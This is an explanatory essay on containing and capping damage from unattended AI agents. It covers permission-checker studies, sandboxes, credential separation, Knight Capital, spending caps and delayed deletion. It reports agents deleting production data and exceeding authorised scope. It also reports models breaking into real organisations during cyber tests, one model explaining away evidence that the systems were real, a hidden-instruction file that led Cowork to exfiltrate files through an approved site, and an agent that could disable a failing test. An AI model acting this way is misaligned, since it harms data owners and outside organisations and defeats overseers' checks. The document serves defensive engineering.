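The 81% comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate*, by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026). They gave Claude Code 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, delete old code branches or clear out stored files. Each request had permitted targets and very similar forbidden ones. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "the stale jobs" for a range of tickets when some jobs in that range belong to a colleague. The agent attempted 253 changes, of which 142 fell outside the permitted set. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, or 81%, with a margin of error from about 74% to 87%.

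Of the 115, 51 were edits to files inside the project, which never reach the classifier. Such edits are easy to undo in most software projects, but here the files held the state of jobs and stored data, so changing them had real consequences. The classifier missed 64 of the 91 actions it did judge, or 70%.

Ji and colleagues point out that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they designed the tasks to be hard. But the requests are not unusual. Anthropic's description of auto mode uses "clean up old branches" and "cancel my job" as examples of vague requests where auto mode should block the agent if it guesses too broadly. In Ji and colleagues' test, auto mode let through 17 of the 22 out-of-scope changes to branches.

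### Rules that nobody told the checker

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated these tasks in November with newer models and three products, and their results explain much of the difference. Claude Code's checker missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%), Codex's missed 78 of 84 (93%) and that of Qwen Code, a Chinese coding agent, missed 28 of 35 (80%). These rates don't rank the checkers, because each checker judged its own agent's actions. The Claude Code figure is also uncertain, because reruns on the same 24 actions produced 10 misses one time and 16 another.

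Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user asked the agent to remove old files but didn't say that it should remove only the user's own. A human reviewer from another team would also have had to guess the rule.

The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating whose items the agent could touch, in which environment and for which part of the software. On the same recorded actions, the checkers did far better:

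| Product | Missed before | Missed after | Wrongly blocked before | Wrongly blocked after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The agents improved even more. Each ran all 128 tasks again with the extra sentence, and none attempted an out-of-scope action in any of the 384 runs. Claude Code left the system in the correct final state in 94% of tasks, up from 25%.

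Using a stronger model as the checker did not have this effect. Codex and Qwen Code missed about as many actions as before. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to one, but only because the stronger model refused to judge any of the harder cases, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. It also wrongly blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions from a different test, up from 23.

Yang and colleagues wrote the extra sentences from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct, but a user in a hurry may not know that a range of tickets includes a colleague's files. Even with the extra sentence, Codex's checker approved 16 of the 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised but only medium risk.

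A checker also needs enough information to apply the rule. A command to cancel job 4812, for example, doesn't show who owns the job. In a test of several models, showing the checkers the output of earlier commands cut their misses on job cancellations from 60% to 4% when the request stated the limits. Claude Code's classifier doesn't receive that output, and Anthropic reports that including it along with the agent's messages made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Both findings may be right, because the output is most useful when the checker has an explicit rule to compare it with.

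Even a complete rule would miss some harmful commands, because they are exactly what the user asked for. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two such cases, both of which auto mode allowed. In one, the user asked the agent to run a deployment tool, which also overwrote the project's source code. In the other, a routine database update also deleted three tables. To catch such cases, the researchers' system first runs the command in a sandbox and shows the checker what changed. It took about three seconds to decide on a typical command, which matters little when an agent is working overnight.

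### Serious harm in real sessions

Tests on chosen actions can't measure how much damage happens in normal use, so Anthropic looked at Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only accounts whose owners had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for it. For instance, deleting rows from a live database scored 7.

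Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those under manual approval and 2.4% of those under auto mode involved harm with a severity of 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested. The rate was lower under auto mode at every level of severity.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they can differ between the modes even if serious harm is equally common in both. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of which do serious harm, and the safety systems flag all 63. If they flag 1,000 manual sessions in total, the share is 6.3%. If they flag 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because blocked commands make a session more likely to be flagged, the share is 2.4%.

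Users also chose their own mode, and people working on live systems may have preferred to approve commands themselves, which would put more of the dangerous work under manual approval. The tester study makes it plausible that auto mode prevents serious harm, and the figures are consistent with that, but they can't establish that it cut the harm by more than half. Anthropic could test this by randomly assigning willing users to each mode and counting serious accidents per 10,000 sessions.

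Despite these results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This seems to conflict with a study in which people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. But reading one migration plan before work begins differs from answering the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon, and users often reject plans. With an unattended agent, the user has to review the plan before leaving, or the agent has to hold the risky step until the user returns.

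## Which limits hold even when the agent is wrong?

A limit holds no matter what the agent decides if software outside the model enforces it and the agent can't change the limit. If the agent at PocketOS had had no connection to Railway, its request to delete the volume would have failed even if nobody had recognised the danger. Security engineers call this containment, which means restricting what a program can do instead of judging each action it tries.

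Containment lets whoever sets it up work out the worst case beforehand. It doesn't improve the agent's decisions, and an agent confined to one folder can still ruin everything in it. If the only safeguard is a permission prompt or an action classifier, the worst case is anything the agent's credentials allow, because either check might let a harmful command through.

### Files, networks and machines

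Claude Code has an optional sandbox for shell commands. Its default rules, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Sandboxing*, let commands read almost the whole computer but change files only in the project folder. The operating system enforces these rules, so they also apply to any script that a command starts. This matters because an agent can do most of its damage through a single script, as on the Windows computer.

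The agent's wide read access exposes keys stored elsewhere on the machine. A user can prevent this by blocking read access to the home folder except for the project. Anything the agent reads still goes to the model provider, even in a sandbox.

Links can defeat rules about which files an agent may change. Suppose an agent may write only inside an old mirror that contains a link to the live project. If the sandbox checks the path as written, a live file reached through the link appears to be inside the mirror, and the agent can delete it. Anthropic therefore advises developers to follow each link to its real location before checking that location against the rules.

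Network rules limit which sites the agent can contact. Claude Code's sandbox sends all traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes requests only to approved sites. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why file and network limits must be used together. A hijacked agent could send out private files if its network access were open, or use open file access to change the system around it and get back onto the network.

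A stronger option is to run the agent in a container or a virtual machine. A container has its own files and network rules but shares the core of the host's operating system. A virtual machine runs a whole operating system, which isolates the agent better but takes more work to set up. Either can enclose the entire agent, whereas the built-in sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex cover only shell commands. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* says Claude Code's built-in sandbox is not enough on its own for fully unattended runs and recommends a container, a virtual machine or a version of the sandbox that wraps the whole program.

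A sandbox on the developer's machine does not separate a company's test system from its live one, since both often run on a hosting company's computers. The PocketOS agent was working in the test system, but the token it found also worked on the live one. A sandbox would not have helped if it allowed calls to Railway, the hosting company, as a job involving Railway might well require.

Properly separating the test system from the live one requires different accounts, different credentials and test data that the company can lose without harm. A token for the test account then can't delete anything live, however broad its permissions are. This fails if someone leaves a live token where the agent can find it, so the files the agent can reach need checking too. An agent that has to look at live data can use a read-only database account.

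### Three designs and what each leaves exposed

Anthropic has built three kinds of containment for three groups of users. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. Each session has its own files, which disappear afterwards. The code can't touch the user's computer, so a mistaken deletion can destroy only the copies in that session. Anthropic's main concern with this design is protecting its own servers and isolating customers from one another. The design is less convenient for users because the agent has no lasting workspace and can't open files on their computers.

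Claude Code runs on the developer's own machine, where the code and tools already are. Anthropic added the sandbox to reduce interruptions, and permission prompts fell by 84% in the company's own use. The same reduction would cut the 300 approvals in the earlier example to 48, and the time spent on them from 50 minutes to eight.

The 84% figure measures interruptions, and Anthropic gives no matching figure for accidents. Forty-eight prompts can still cause approval fatigue. But the sandbox limits the commands run inside it even when nobody is paying attention. The project folder is still exposed, and it may contain the only copy of recent work.

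Some tools don't work in this sandbox, including Docker, a common tool for running containers. When a command fails because of the sandbox, the agent may ask to run it outside. A developer who can read the command may be able to judge that request. Users can switch this exception off, which makes sense before an overnight run.

Claude Cowork is for office workers, who shouldn't have to judge shell commands. Its code runs in a virtual machine on the user's computer, and the virtual machine can access only the folders the user shares. The agent can still damage those folders, but the user can share each one as read-only, as readable and writable, or as writable without deletion. The last option would stop an agent from deleting a contract, though presumably not from overwriting its text.

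Virtual machines are slower to start, and the first version of Cowork stopped working entirely if its virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's control loop outside the virtual machine so that the agent could still respond and help with the fault, but the code the agent runs stayed inside. Anthropic also moved locally installed tools outside, partly because some need to reach other programs on the computer. It now treats these tools like any other software the user installs, so the virtual machine does not limit what they can damage.

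| Design | What the agent's code can still damage | Cost in convenience |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary container on Anthropic's servers | files in that session | no lasting workspace, no access to the user's own files |
| Sandbox on the developer's computer | the project folder | some tools fail, and the user must judge exceptions |
| Virtual machine on the user's computer | the shared folders | slow start, and more that can break |

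The table leaves out anything the agent does through connected services. An agent in a sealed container can still delete a user's calendar if the user has connected it and allowed changes.

Anthropic's principle is to match the strength of the isolation to the user's ability to supervise. This implies that unattended work needs strict isolation even for experts, because a developer who understands shell commands can't check them while asleep.

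### Fixing a bug overnight

Suppose the parser from the earlier example misreads dates on some invoices. The developer wants an agent to fix it between 18:00 and 08:00. The agent needs the code, a way to run the tests and a place to leave its work. It runs in a container that the developer will throw away in the morning, under these rules:

| | Allow | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Files | a fresh copy of the repository, a temporary folder, invented test invoices | the home folder, other projects, live settings, stored keys |
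| Network | the model provider, the package library for downloads, the code-hosting service through a proxy | the hosting company, the live database, email, chat, everything else |
| Repository | read this repository, push to one new branch, open a draft pull request | change the main branch, approve, merge, delete other branches, change settings |

Existing products can enforce most of this. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes settings that limit an agent to listed sites and to the types of web request normally used for reading. In the web version of Claude Code, a proxy checks that a push is going to the agreed branch before it adds the real credential. GitHub's cloud agent, Copilot, can push to only one branch, and according to GitHub it can't approve or merge its own work. Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com* says the agent gets none of the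 organisation's stored secrets unless someone adds them to its environment.

The worst the agent can do is open a bad draft pull request on its own branch or wreck its own copy of the code, which leaves the original intact. If it concludes that the real problem is a faulty record in the live database, it can't change the record because it has no route to that database and no password for it. If it installs a malicious package, the package has no more access than the agent does.

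That answer depends on what happens after a push. Some companies automatically build and publish every new branch, so the agent could put code online without anyone's approval. Microsoft's page describes a safeguard in which automated jobs triggered by Copilot's pull requests wait for approval from someone with write access. The answer also assumes a private repository. In a public one, anyone could immediately read the draft, including any secret the agent had copied into it.

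The rules don't ensure that the fix is correct. The agent could disable the failing date test, see the remaining tests pass and submit the result. It would have stayed within every limit, and only the reviewer could catch the problem.

These limits can also stop the agent from finishing. The bug may appear only on a real customer's invoice, or a test may need a download from a site that isn't on the list. The developer can reduce this risk by running the tests once in the container before leaving. If the agent still gets stuck, it should record what it needed and stop. The developer loses a night's work, but can then add the missing site to the list and run the job again.

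Anthropic also advises users to review writable folders after an unattended run. An agent that can write to its own configuration files may leave a setting that takes effect outside the sandbox the next time the agent starts. Deleting the container removes that problem if the files were inside it.

### Data that left through an approved site

An agent that can reach only approved sites can still leak data through one of them. An outside researcher showed Anthropic that this could happen with Claude Cowork. Claude followed hidden instructions in a malicious file in the shared folder and sent other files from the folder to the attacker's account on Anthropic's own service, which was an approved site.

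Cowork has to contact Anthropic's service to work, so the service's address was on the approved list. The proxy found the address there and let the files through. Anthropic says the data was exfiltrated even though the sandbox "worked perfectly."

The company had thought of the list as places Claude could talk to. It now thinks of each entry as a grant of capability, because permitting a site permits every function available there. Anthropic's service, for example, accepts file uploads to any customer's account as well as questions for the model. The company fixed this by adding a second proxy inside the virtual machine, which passes only requests that carry that session's token.

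The same reasoning applies when no attacker is involved. A network rule that let the PocketOS agent contact Railway to manage web domains would also have let it delete storage. Similarly, an agent allowed to contact a code-hosting site to read documentation could also publish a private file there.

Someone writing an approved list therefore has to consider what the agent could do at each site with the credentials it holds, and with credentials that somebody else might supply. Allowing only read requests helps, although even these can carry some data in the address requested. OpenAI points out that an update may give a read-only connected tool the ability to write, and recommends keeping new functions blocked until someone has reviewed them.

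### Isolation that shut out the security team

Many companies run endpoint detection software on employees' computers, which monitors what programs do and alerts the security team to suspicious activity. When companies were considering Claude Cowork, their security teams asked why this software couldn't monitor the agent. Claude ran inside a virtual machine, and the isolation that confined it also hid its activity. The software could detect the virtual machine only as a single program with unreadable contents.

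Anthropic currently lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, and accepts that this isn't live monitoring. If an agent starts damaging a shared folder at 01:00, the security team might not learn the details until 09:00. The logs may also reveal little, because a leak like the one through Anthropic's own service is recorded as a successful request that the rules allowed.

For most unattended jobs this is probably a good trade, because an enforced limit works even when nobody is awake to respond to an alert. Companies can also recover some of the lost visibility by recording activity at the virtual machine's boundary. A proxy can log every site the agent contacts, and a storage service can log every deletion.

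### The test environment that was online

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how some of the company's models attacked real organisations during tests, which Anthropic discovered in July 2026. The company tests how well new models can break into computers by giving them an invented target and a hidden piece of information to find. Another company, Irregular, had built the environments for some of these tests. According to its prompts, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

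After OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. One invented target shared its name with a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 took login details from that company and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software online for about an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's systems and stopped once it concluded that they were real.

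The earliest of these incidents dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything. In August, the company found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

Anthropic first explained that the models had reasonably mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. In September, it withdrew much of that explanation. Opus 4.7 had recognized that the company was real and assumed it was a permitted target. Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated despite considerable evidence that they weren't. When researchers replayed parts of that run with clearer evidence, its behavior barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

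The later account supports containment more strongly than the earlier one. If the models had only been misinformed, an accurate prompt might have been enough. It might still have helped with Opus 4.7, which attacked much less often when replays included clues that it had no authorisation. But a model that explains away evidence may also explain away a prompt. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as planned.

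These jobs were unusual because the prompts asked the models to attack something, and the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. But the mistaken belief about the boundary is much more common. The PocketOS agent guessed that its deletion would affect only staging, and a developer who has switched on a sandbox may be just as wrong about what it covers.

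### Testing the boundary

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Nobody had confirmed that it was correct. A single attempt to open an outside website from inside an affected environment would have exposed the error. Watching the models was a much less reliable way to find it. A reviewer who read 100 randomly chosen runs out of 141,006 would have had less than a 1% chance of seeing any of the six.

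Anthropic now asks outside testers to check that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for a way out, under close supervision and without internet access, and tell it to stop and report if it finds one. Before starting, they should confirm that the task has a solution, because an agent with an impossible task often looks for another route. Prompts should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as facts about the environment, because a false statement of fact gives the model a reason to doubt that what it finds is real.

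A developer can do a smaller version of this for the overnight bug fix in a few minutes. From inside the container, they try to open a site that isn't on the list, write a file outside the project, and push a harmless change to the main branch of a practice repository with the same rules. All three should fail. Then they check that the agent can run the tests and push to its own branch, since people will be tempted to remove a boundary that blocks the job.

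Without such a check, a missing boundary is easy to overlook. In May 2026, if Claude Code's built-in sandbox couldn't start, the program by default showed a warning and ran commands without the sandbox, so a user who had already gone home wouldn't have known. A setting makes the program stop instead. The version that wraps the whole program has a safer default: it blocks the network and nearly all writing if it finds no settings file. But it still starts normally, so Anthropic tells users, "Don't take a clean start as proof your settings loaded."

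A boundary can also take effect too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let a project's files run code before the user had agreed to trust the folder, even though the trust prompt itself worked. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making the software wait for the user's answer before reading those files.

In Anthropic's experience, the standard tools for isolating programs have held up well, but the parts it built itself have failed, including the proxy that let files out of Cowork. Most companies will also write their own lists of which sites and folders an agent can access, so those lists deserve the most testing.

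Testing can't find every hole. In the OpenAI incident that prompted Anthropic's review, the environment was properly closed and would presumably have passed a simple connection test, but the models got out through a previously unknown software flaw. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI is now investing in automated tests in which models continuously probe its boundaries with simulated attacks. OpenAI is also changing its network so that a break-in at one point doesn't automatically open up the rest, which helps even when the tests miss something.

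### Putting the limit next to the system it protects

OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. Suppose a company wants a person to approve every refund above $50. It could write that rule in the agent's prompt, but the agent may ignore it. It could instead build the limit into the agent's refund tool, which would then refuse an unapproved $400 request. But if the agent can also run scripts and finds a payment key, it can bypass the tool's limit by contacting the payment service directly. The limit also wouldn't apply to a second agent that uses a different tool.

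If the payment service enforces the ceiling, it rejects the $400 refund whether the request comes from the tool, a script or another agent. The company also has only one rule to maintain and test, where it might otherwise need one for each agent.

The service also usually has better information. Claude Code's built-in proxy allows or blocks requests by site name and doesn't read encrypted traffic, so it can't distinguish a request to list storage volumes from a request to delete one. The hosting company can see which command it received and check whether the volume holds live data. Similarly, a code-hosting service can check which branch a change is for, and a database can check whether a command reads or deletes data.

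Customers can't put the limit there if the service has no setting for it, as seems to have been the case with Railway's tokens. The next best place is a credential broker that checks each request, as long as every route to the service goes through it.

Even a well-placed limit fails if the agent can change it. An agent whose token can edit the repository's settings can turn off the rule that protects the main branch, and one that has the payment account's administrator password can raise its own refund ceiling. An agent that treats obstacles as problems to solve might well try. The credentials that set a limit therefore have to be kept out of the agent's reach.

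## How can damage be capped, stopped and undone?

A useful agent can do some harm even within well-placed limits, because a refund agent has to send refunds and a cleanup job has to delete files. The size of the loss depends on how many wrong actions go through before something stops them, and how many of those can be reversed. Stock-trading firms faced this problem years before AI agents existed, because their programs send orders faster than anyone can read them.

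### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million because of a botched software update. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, set out its findings in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

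Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. From 27 July, Knight copied new code to the router's eight servers in stages, and a technician missed one server. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

The eighth server still held the code for Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had once stopped Power Peg from sending more small orders when the customer's order was complete. Knight moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the old code. The new software reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When orders with that setting reached the eighth server, the old code started sending small orders, with no working check to stop it when the customer's order was complete.

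The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Each minute eventually cost Knight about $10 million. The firm was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy back.

From about 8:01 that morning, nearly an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

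When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in an account that held trades the system couldn't match to an order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits, sent no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy.

Knight's engineers tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which set off Power Peg on those servers too. This made the loss larger, though undoing a recent change is usually a sensible response to a fault. Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

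An automatic stop at $2 million in positions would have greatly reduced Knight's loss. Knight finished with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, so at a steady pace it would have reached the limit in less than a second. It lost about 7% of the value of those positions, which on $2 million would be $140,000. Orders already on their way would have made the loss somewhat higher, but the stop would have worked without anyone having to find out what Power Peg was. Knight already had automatic shutdowns of this kind for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

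### Limits before a trade, pauses after a crash

The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

The rule requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach the market. The checks must block orders that would take a customer, or the broker as a whole, past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block likely mistakes, such as apparent duplicates and orders with an unreasonable price or size. The broker must review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

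Knight checked orders before they reached the router, but those checks covered only 212 ordinary customer orders. The router created the errors afterwards. The SEC therefore faulted Knight for having no adequate check at the last point before orders left the firm.

Trading halts apply to everyone trading in a whole market or a single share. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss soon afterwards, and a few shares briefly traded for a cent. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover shortly afterwards. US exchanges then introduced five-minute pauses for individual shares whose price moved by 10% within five minutes, so that people could check whether the price made sense. Price bands, which block trades at prices too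 far from a recent average, later replaced these pauses.

A trading halt triggered by price moves can fail to stop a firm that is making thousands of bad trades at ordinary prices. Knight Capital's trades dominated the market in 37 stocks whose prices moved by more than 10%, but the firm built up unwanted positions in 154 stocks. It also needed a limit on its own trading.

### What agents' work has instead of a price

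Much of this also applies to agents. A refund service can compare the total it has paid with a ceiling, much as a broker compares its positions with its capital. A second person can confirm that a new rule has reached every server. Comparing what goes into a program with what comes out also helps. A job to clear out a mirror of 7,332 files shouldn't delete 55,550, just as 212 customer orders shouldn't produce 4 million trades.

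Other trading checks depend on dollar values, which agents' work may not have. Every share order has one, so a firm can add up thousands of orders and stop trading at a set total. Refunds and cloud services have prices too, but a file, a database row or an email usually doesn't. Limits on those have to count items, and a count is a poor measure of harm. At PocketOS, the agent destroyed the company's production data with a single deletion, which only a limit of zero would have prevented.

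Each type of action can have its own limit. An overnight cleanup might be allowed to delete 1,000 temporary files and 20 project files but no databases. Someone has to decide which files count as temporary and will sometimes get it wrong, but separate limits are still much better than a single limit for all actions.

Markets also supply a recent price to check each order against, but there is no similar reference for checking whether an agent should rewrite a settings file. Knight could sell the shares it had bought by mistake, though at a loss, whereas a company can't buy replacements for its deleted records.

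### Caps on rate, spending and running time

OpenAI says companies should test for runaway execution, in which an agent repeats an action until it disrupts a service, runs up costs or spreads an error. The protection is an enforced limit on both the agent's own work and the work it delegates. If an agent with a $50 budget starts ten helpers, each with its own $50, together they can spend $550, so they should all draw on one budget.

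A rate cap limits how quickly a loss grows, and a total cap limits how large it can get. The customer-service agent from the earlier example wrongly sends a $40 refund every two minutes, which costs $9,600 over an eight-hour night. A rate cap of ten refunds an hour reduces that to $3,200. A total cap of $1,000 a night stops the agent after 25 refunds, about 50 minutes in.

The company can set such a cap from its own records. If genuine overnight refunds usually total $300 and have never exceeded $700, a cap of $1,000 should rarely interfere. When it does, perhaps because a faulty product has led to a rush of real claims, some customers have to wait until morning for their money. That delay does little harm, so the cap can be fairly tight. Delays matter more for stranded travellers, so an agent that rebooks them needs a looser cap or a person on call who can raise it.

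For a new kind of job, there are no past runs to base a cap on. The agent can instead do a dry run, listing what it would delete without deleting anything, and the user can set the cap from that list. But the cap won't work if the dry run makes the same mistake as the real deletion. On the Windows computer, a dry run that followed the same links into the live project would have reported about 55,000 files, and a cap based on that count would have allowed the whole deletion. Counting the mirror's own files separately would have revealed the discrepancy.

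The expected bill is a natural starting point for setting a spending cap. The developer with the oversized Azure database expected to pay about $30 over six months, or $5 a month. The database alone cost $375 a month, so a $20 cap would have taken effect on the second day.

A spending cap would have to be enforced automatically. Many cloud budgets only send an email when spending passes the limit, and emails can go unread, as 97 did at Knight. A cap that shuts everything down is only a nuisance in a test environment, but it could take an online shop offline over a $20 overrun. For live systems it makes more sense to block new purchases and leave existing services running.

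A limit on running time mainly catches agents that are stuck. If a job normally takes two hours, stopping it after four leaves room for a slow run. Stopping an agent that isn't stuck loses any unsaved work, so the agent should save its progress as it goes. A time limit won't stop a script that does its damage in 103 seconds. It also wouldn't have ended the charges for the Azure database, so anything an agent creates on a paid service needs its own expiry date.

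### Holding changes for review

With staged changes, an agent prepares an action but doesn't carry it out. Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, offers this in its dashboard. According to Abdelwahab, additions, edits and removals collect in a list and take effect only when the user deploys them. The user can discard individual items first. Railway's built-in agent stages every destructive operation.

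Abdelwahab writes in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* that Railway also requires an administrator to deploy a destructive change, with a second login step if the administrator's account has one set up. The PocketOS agent faced none of these safeguards because it sent its request directly to Railway's API. Staging protects a system only if the agent has no way around it and can't approve the changes it stages.

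It is better for an unattended agent to hold only the actions that would be hard to reverse until the user can approve them. Holding everything would bring back approval fatigue, with 300 changes waiting for the user at 08:00. In an overnight database migration, the agent could copy the data and test the copy by itself, then leave only the deletion of the old database for the user to approve.

Holding a harmless change delays the work, and the delay can be long when later steps depend on that change. The list can also go out of date. A database that nobody was using at 02:00 may be in use by 09:00, so the system should repeat its checks just before it applies the change.

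### Halting on unusual activity

A cap stops an agent when a single count reaches a fixed number, while an automatic halt can respond to a pattern. For example, it can stop an agent that normally edits a few files but suddenly deletes hundreds, or one that gets the same error 50 times in a row.

The right sensitivity for an automatic halt depends on the cost of missing a bad job and the cost of stopping a good one. For example, a company might run 1,000 unattended jobs a month, two of which would each cause $5,000 of damage. A monitor that stops 90% of bad jobs in time would save an average of $9,000 a month. If it also stopped 2% of good jobs, or about 20, and each stop wasted a night's work worth $200, the false alarms would cost about $4,000, leaving a net saving of about $5,000. If it stopped 5% of good jobs, the false alarms would cost about $10,000, and the company would lose about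 $1,000 a month.

These figures are invented, but they show why accidents have to be fairly common or fairly expensive before a monitor that often raises false alarms is worth using. They also show why it helps to make each halt less disruptive. A trading pause does little harm because the market reopens after a few minutes, but an agent that pauses at 01:00 may wait seven hours for someone to look at it. The company can reduce the disruption by halting only one kind of action, such as deletions, while tests continue. OpenAI similarly advises limiting automated responses to bounded containment actions that the company has approved in advance.

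A few events should never occur, so no statistics are needed to treat them as warning signs. For example, a job in a closed training environment has no reason to be online. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says that OpenAI automatically stops a job if its monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For an office agent, an attempt to delete a backup could trigger the same automatic stop.

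A halt can also do harm by stopping a job halfway. Halting an agent that has moved half the customer records to a new database may leave both databases unusable. Whoever sets up the halt therefore needs to decide in advance where the job can safely stop and how to return to that point. Knight's engineers had to improvise this while the firm was losing $10 million a minute.

### Forty-eight hours to change your mind

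Delayed deletion leaves time to notice and undo a mistake. When a user deletes a storage volume in Railway's dashboard, Railway schedules the deletion for 48 hours later and emails the administrators. If someone cancels within that period, Railway restores the volume. Otherwise, it destroys the data when the period ends.

Until April 2026, deletions through the API skipped this delay. The code that Abdelwahab published shows how such a gap can arise. The function that deletes a volume applies the delay only if the request specifies it and includes details of the user and the change. Otherwise, it deletes the volume at once. A safer design would delay by default and require a special request for immediate deletion.

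A Railway customer ran into the gap 11 days before PocketOS did. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a post on Railway's support forum, describes a database that wouldn't start because two volumes were attached at the same place. On 13 April, the customer deleted one of them through the API to clear the conflict, but it was the one with the production data. The post doesn't mention an AI agent, and a person could easily have made this mistake.

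A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. The employee did not mention the off-site disaster copies from which Railway later recovered PocketOS's data. The thread doesn't show whether this customer got anything back, and Railway's forum software marked it as solved only because nobody had posted for a while.

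Railway closed the gap only after the PocketOS deletion drew wide attention. Abdelwahab says the company now delays deleting backups as well.

The delay before a deletion becomes permanent should be longer than the time it takes someone to notice the mistake. Forty-eight hours is enough for a busy database on a weekday, because customers will complain within minutes. But if an agent deletes a little-used archive at 17:00 on a Friday, the 48-hour delay ends at 17:00 on Sunday, 16 hours before the office opens. Seven days would cover weekends and most public holidays.

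If permanent deletion is delayed, the company pays for storage it doesn't need when the deletion was right, and a full disk stays full for longer. Some data should not be kept for weeks, such as records that a customer has legally required the company to erase. The company can make an exception for such data, but the agent must not be able to use it. The delay also protects only the data, so the service that relied on it can still stop until someone restores the volume.

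### A backup that didn't work

Delayed deletion fails if nobody notices the mistake in time, or if the system storing the data breaks. A separate backup protects the data in both cases, if the backup works.

*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster TV4 investigated the reported deletion of the whole second season of *The Challenge Sverige* and found that a person had made the mistake and no AI was involved. In October 2026, a Swedish newspaper had reported that an AI agent deleted the season shortly before its premiere. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) relayed the claim that the production company, Mastiff, had let an agent into its server.

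The case is still useful because an agent would have caused the same recovery problem. It shows that a company can lose most of what it has paid for even if all its original material survives. TV4's programme director said the backup hadn't worked. The raw footage survived, but the edited episodes did not, so the producers had to re-edit the season and TV4 moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) cites the newspaper's estimate of hundreds of days of lost work.

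A company can only know that a backup works by restoring it. It can do this every month on a spare machine, checking that the newest files are there and that the software can open them. It should also time the restore, since a backup that takes four days to restore may be of little help to a car rental firm with customers waiting.

How often a company should make backups depends on how much work it can bear to repeat. With nightly backups, it loses at most about a day's work. It makes sense to make an extra backup just before an overnight agent job starts.

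The copy also has to be stored where the agent's credentials don't work, ideally in a different account with a different password. Staff should first restore it to a separate place and compare it with the live database. If they wrongly conclude that the database is damaged and replace it with last night's copy, they erase today's orders.

### Stopping the agent leaves its keys working

OpenAI points out that stopping an agent's execution and revoking its authority are separate operations, and that people responding to an agent doing damage need to be able to do both. Ending a task may leave a token valid at another service, and cancelling a credential doesn't stop work that has already begun.

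| What is happening | If someone stops only the agent | If someone cancels only its credentials |
|---|---|---|
| A script is deleting files on the same computer | it stops only if the off switch also ends programs the agent started | the script continues, since it needs no token |
| The agent is sending refunds one at a time | the refunds stop | the payment service refuses further refunds |
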